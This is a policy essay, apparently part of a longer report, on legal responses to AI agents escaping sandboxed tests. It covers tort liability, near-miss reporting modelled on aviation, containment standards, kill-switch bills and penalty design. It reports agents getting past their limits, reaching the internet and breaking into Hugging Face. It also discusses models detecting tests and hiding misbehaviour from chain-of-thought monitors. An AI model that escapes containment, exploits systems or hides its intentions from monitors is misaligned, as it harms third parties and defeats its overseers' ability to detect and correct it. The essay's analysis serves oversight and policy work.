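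Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He reasoned that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so even a careful developer imposes serious risks on others. Under negligence, that developer pays nothing if its precautions were reasonable. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence encourages people to be careful but gives them no reason to do a dangerous thing less often. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to consider whether each hacking test was worth running.

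Weil also wanted courts to use punitive damages to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $100 million. A large developer could pay that much after the near miss, but not $10 trillion after the catastrophe.

Current law gives courts little room to do this. Punitive damages normally require worse conduct than carelessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, the punitive award would usually have to be less than $20 million.

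The usual argument against strict liability is that negligence law is enough when ordinary care would prevent the accident. Judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a chemical that leaked from a railway car. The 2026 break-ins mostly resemble that leak, because better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented them or limited the damage. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also reserves strict liability for activities with a highly significant risk of *physical* harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and the Hugging Face attack caused no known physical harm.

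Strict liability could also discourage useful tests. Testing a model's hacking ability in a sandbox benefits the public, and a developer that skips the test to avoid liability may release a more dangerous model. The developer would also be liable for harm from the release, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Negligence law seems adequate for the incidents so far. The case for strict liability will become stronger if models begin to escape from carefully isolated tests.

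### Evidence after the fact

General law has so far been most useful for demanding evidence. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all material related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Investigators with subpoenas can ask about OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the June alert, which METR had agreed not to examine. They can also seek evidence from people a company would prefer to keep quiet. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the investigation.

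But subpoenas do not guarantee quick answers. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

Lawsuits may also make companies less candid. LASST drew much of its account of the attack from the reports that OpenAI and METR had published voluntarily, and companies' lawyers will notice that less informative reports would have given LASST less to quote. By 30 September OpenAI had also notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, and some of those organisations could become plaintiffs. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies would also face a penalty for staying silent.

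Compensation depends on a victim who knows what happened and is willing to sue. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group had stepped in because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. Whitmer thought there were structural reasons for this. One plausible reason is that Hugging Face's business depends on good relations with AI developers.

General law is also slow. California sued 18 weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A court can order a company to stop before it does harm, and on 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. But someone has to know about the danger before they can ask for such an order. In May and June, only OpenAI knew that its agents were getting past their limits, and nothing in negligence or consumer law required it to warn the government or the companies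 at risk.

The threat of paying damages also weakens as the possible harm grows. Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company has $500 billion and its model causes $5 trillion in damage, the victims can recover at most a tenth of what they lost. The company therefore has less reason to prevent the disaster than if it had to pay for all the damage. This hardly matters for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could easily afford the damages, but it matters a great deal for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

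## Should loss of control have rules of its own?

Regulating loss of control requires some duties that misuse rules lack, mainly on how developers contain and monitor models they have not released. Legislators could add most of these duties to existing laws now, because a rule about where a model runs can be applied without measuring the model's tendencies. Designing penalties that don't reward developers for training models to misbehave out of sight is harder.

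### Amend, start afresh or wait

OpenAI, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Representative Subramanyam all want to amend existing rules or pending bills. Their approach has practical advantages. California already has an office that receives reports, and the large developers have published safety frameworks. If legislators had kept SB 53's original words on property damage, the law would very probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Having two separate regimes would also mean testing the same models twice for the same hacking skills.

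But an amended law can keep the faults of the text it starts from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in June, under which Congress would write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. If Congress had done this before July, California's injury requirement would probably have become the national rule.

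Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed separate duties in July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

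The argument for separate duties is that lowering the harm requirement corrects only one of the assumptions behind misuse rules. A developer would have to report more escapes but would still have no duty to isolate its tests or track copies of its models. A duty to be able to shut down every copy might have helped OpenAI, which at first missed a related version of its research model when it shut the model down.

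The Kill Switch bill's weakness is its breadth. It describes a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Another report on the site, from Lieu's office, lists triggers that include hiding capabilities, evading shutdown, 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The numerical thresholds are far lower than SB 53's, and the general definition could cover a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. Setting different duties for different degrees of loss of control, as Apollo Research advises, would help. A developer might have to report a small deviation, but only a serious event would justify a shutdown order.

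David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, is the most prominent opponent of new rules. He told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Product liability would do little about escapes during testing. The EU's new rules on strict product liability, which start on 9 December, have the same limit. They also compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under them.

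A better argument for waiting is that a legislature that adopted a propensity test now might be stuck with a bad one, though the sources that support this argument do not call for delay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found a lack of stable scientific consensus and warned that some new safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. Even technical definitions can be hard to change. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Trust but Verify*, to which Ziosi also contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench bad policy and acting late can leave society exposed.

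This is a good reason to keep propensity thresholds out of the law for now. But rules on a model's surroundings, which Stix and colleagues recommend, do not have to wait, because an engineer can already check whether a test machine has a route to the internet. Stix and colleagues warn that this approach may become less effective, because commercial pressure will lead companies to give their models more access.

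The proposals differ a great deal in how much they would have changed in 2026.

| Proposed duty | Where it appears | Likely effect on the 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Contain models under test | Subramanyam's planned addition to the FRONTIER Act | Large, if someone checked the sandboxes beforehand |
| Report escapes that harm nobody | FRONTIER Act, AB 1 | Could have produced a warning in late May |
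| Be able to shut down every copy | AI Kill Switch Act | Small: OpenAI could already stop the test |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Amodei's plan, AB 1 | Possibly large, if they had heard about the June alert |
| Obey government orders to stop training or internal use | Amodei's plan; FRONTIER Act in emergencies | Small unless the government knew of the problem |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei's plan | Small: hacking tests could continue |

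### Rules for models that nobody has released

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, argued that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Kwon and Casper's later study of regulatory gaps reached a similar conclusion. The main worry in this research is that a misaligned model could help build its successors and pass its faults on to them. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a map of how automated AI research could lead to loss of control.

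Regulators in other fields act before a product goes on sale. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government. If a pathogen gets past the primary containment barriers, the laboratory must report it as soon as it finds out, even if nobody falls ill. In the late 2010s laboratories filed roughly 200 such reports a year, a manageable number. The European Commission's comparison of an escaped model to a laboratory virus therefore suggests a sensible trigger for reporting, which is the breach of containment itself, whether or not it causes damage.

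A containment standard for AI tests could apply the same idea earlier. Before running a dangerous test, a developer would have to show that the sandbox has no open route to the internet, that agents cannot leave files for one another, and that a monitor stays on when the misuse filters are off. The developer would also have to name someone with the authority to stop the test. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It might not have caught the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, so the developer would still need the monitor and someone who could stop the test.

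No bill yet contains a full standard. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on deploying agents safely. The guidelines would be for organisations that deploy agents, but the 2026 break-ins happened in developers' own tests.

The stage at which a rule applies matters as much as what it requires. In November, Amodei proposed that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. Rules that start at training improve on rules that start at release, since the first known attack on OpenAI's package server came during a training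 run. But an assessment at the start of training can't describe behavior the model hasn't learned yet, so developers would need to update it with what their monitors find.

### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

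The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

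AI developers similarly failed to share warnings in 2026. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If OpenAI had shared what its staff noticed in late May, Anthropic might have started its search about eight weeks earlier.

The most common objection to near-miss reporting is that trivial cases would bury the serious ones. This could happen if the law counts every broken rule. At a rate of 0.01%, the upper limit Anthropic gave for how often Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions, a company that checked 10 million outputs a month would have to report 1,000 cases, most of them minor.

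Near-miss reporting works in aviation partly because the definitions are workable. The FAA treats two aircraft that pass within 500 feet of each other as a near collision. AI has no equivalent distance, but a regulator could define incidents by which barriers a model got past. If a model got past one barrier and another stopped it, the developer would file a confidential report. If it got past the last one, the developer would have to report within a day or two. Developers could report guessed passwords and similar lapses as a quarterly total. Under these rules, the failed attack of 8 May might appear only in the quarterly total, but the internet access of late May would have required a report within a day or two.

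Other features of the aviation scheme are harder to copy. Pilots can report anonymously because there are thousands of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the test would often identify the developer. Immunity is also more troubling when a company is reporting. A pilot who makes an honest mistake has every reason to avoid a crash, whereas a developer may save money by running a test with weak barriers. If reporting gave the company immunity, negligence law would do much less to deter such tests.

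A better arrangement would protect individual employees who report, while keeping the company liable. The law could also limit how plaintiffs use the report. American law keeps National Transportation Safety Board accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use the facts investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would ease the worry that companies will publish less after seeing plaintiffs quote their reports.

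Aviation also separates confidential reporting from accident investigation, and its accident investigators can issue subpoenas. The United States tried something similar for cyberattacks in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and no statute to protect it. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during an investigation. An AI investigator would need a firmer legal basis.

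### Assessors and false assurance

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September, set up a system for outside assessment but do not require anyone to use it. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for AI audits, according to a July analysis from the California State Assembly.

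AB 1405 sets standards for auditors, including independence, as CIO Dive reported. According to a July 2025 analysis from the California Legislature, the bill covered only audits that another state law requires, and California had not yet enacted any such requirement. If the final text kept that definition, the registry will be of little use until the legislature passes a bill like AB 1.

Amodei's plan would make outside scrutiny compulsory in two ways. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models for risks that include loss of control, and evaluators inside each company would get "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The second would have been more useful in July, because METR's investigators arrived after the event. An evaluator already inside the company on 27 June might have asked why the test was still running.

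Such access can also give false assurance, because a company could cite a clean assessment as proof that its model is safe even though the model may have recognised the tests. An assessor should therefore certify only what it can check. It can attack the sandbox with the strongest model available, plant examples of misbehaviour to see how many the monitor catches, and run a drill to find out whether an alert stops a test. The certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model or the sandbox.

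Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings, because tests that look only at behaviour can be unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested. Such access would provide better evidence, but still not enough to certify that a model will never try to escape.

An auditor that depends on a few large clients also has a reason to be lenient with them. AB 1 would avoid this problem by having the state assign evaluators.

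### The power to stop, and a compulsory wait

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, or frontier training and deployment inside a company, if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had called in June for mandatory testing for loss of control and automated research. The November plan goes further by proposing a limit on how fast AI can improve AI.

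A power to block training would partly fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act between receiving reports and declaring an emergency. It could have kept OpenAI's tests offline in early July if the regulator knew about the compromised server and the law treated a test as internal deployment. "Unacceptable" is a vague standard, though, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Amodei accepts this danger and wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

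Under the speed limit, a model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future models for 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The purpose of the wait is to find a misaligned model's faults before it works on its successor. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

Events in 2026 suggest that what a developer does during the wait matters more than its length. Anthropic took more than six months to discover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a 90-day wait without a search would have ended before the company knew about it. But when Anthropic did search in July, it found three other break-ins in about a day. A useful law would list the checks that a developer must complete before the wait can end. It would also require containment throughout, because developers would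 probably run many of their most dangerous tests during the wait.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," and added that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In reply, VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

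That reply explains why a regulator might care about small models, but it doesn't show that small companies could afford the rules. Revenue thresholds address that problem more directly. Several frontier laws already exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties, although Lawfare reports that startups doubt such exemptions spare them. Large customers might, for example, demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

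The accusation of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Established companies could shape the standards for licensed testing to suit their own methods. The waiting period would mostly burden the leading company, since a competitor with a less capable model could deploy it immediately. A containment standard would require little of a company that does not run dangerous tests on powerful agents.

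Anyone who would leave safety to developers, as Sacks prefers, also has to account for the careless ones. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Amodei argues that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. The 2026 incidents support this argument, since the companies involved had some of the most detailed safety policies.

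### Could penalties teach models to hide?

A developer that is fined every time its model escapes can reduce the fines by training the model not to try. It can also reduce them, perhaps unintentionally, by training the model to try only when nobody will notice. Aircraft do not adapt to reporting rules in this way, which is the most important difference between AI and aviation.

Suppose a company's models make 100 forbidden attempts a month and its monitor catches 80. The company then retrains the models. If the training reduces the attempts to 20 and the monitor still catches 80% of them, the company reports 16 and misses 4. If the training only makes the models harder to catch, they might still make 100 attempts while the monitor catches only 16 and misses 84. A regulator who looked only at the reports couldn't distinguish these outcomes, because the company would report 16 attempts in both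 cases.

Experimental evidence supports this concern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. When this pressure was too strong, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Such a change would make incidents harder to investigate, because investigators understood the July attack largely by reading the agents' written reasoning.

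The incentive to hide misbehaviour exists even without a new law. Companies already want to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, and they train their models against misconduct for commercial reasons. But a law that fined companies for each reported escape would strengthen that incentive and discourage them from looking for escapes. The Kill Switch bill's trigger for models that hide their capabilities has a similar flaw, because a developer that searches hard for this behaviour is more likely to find something that could lead to a shutdown order.

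Regulators should therefore mainly penalize conduct that the developer controls, such as running a test without a monitor, ignoring an alert or failing to report a breach. A developer that promptly reports a contained escape should not be fined, although it would still have to compensate anyone the escape harmed. Regulators also need to know the monitor's detection rate, because a fall in reports is good news only if the monitor still catches as large a share of incidents as before. An outside assessor could measure this rate by keeping a separate monitor that the developer never uses in training.
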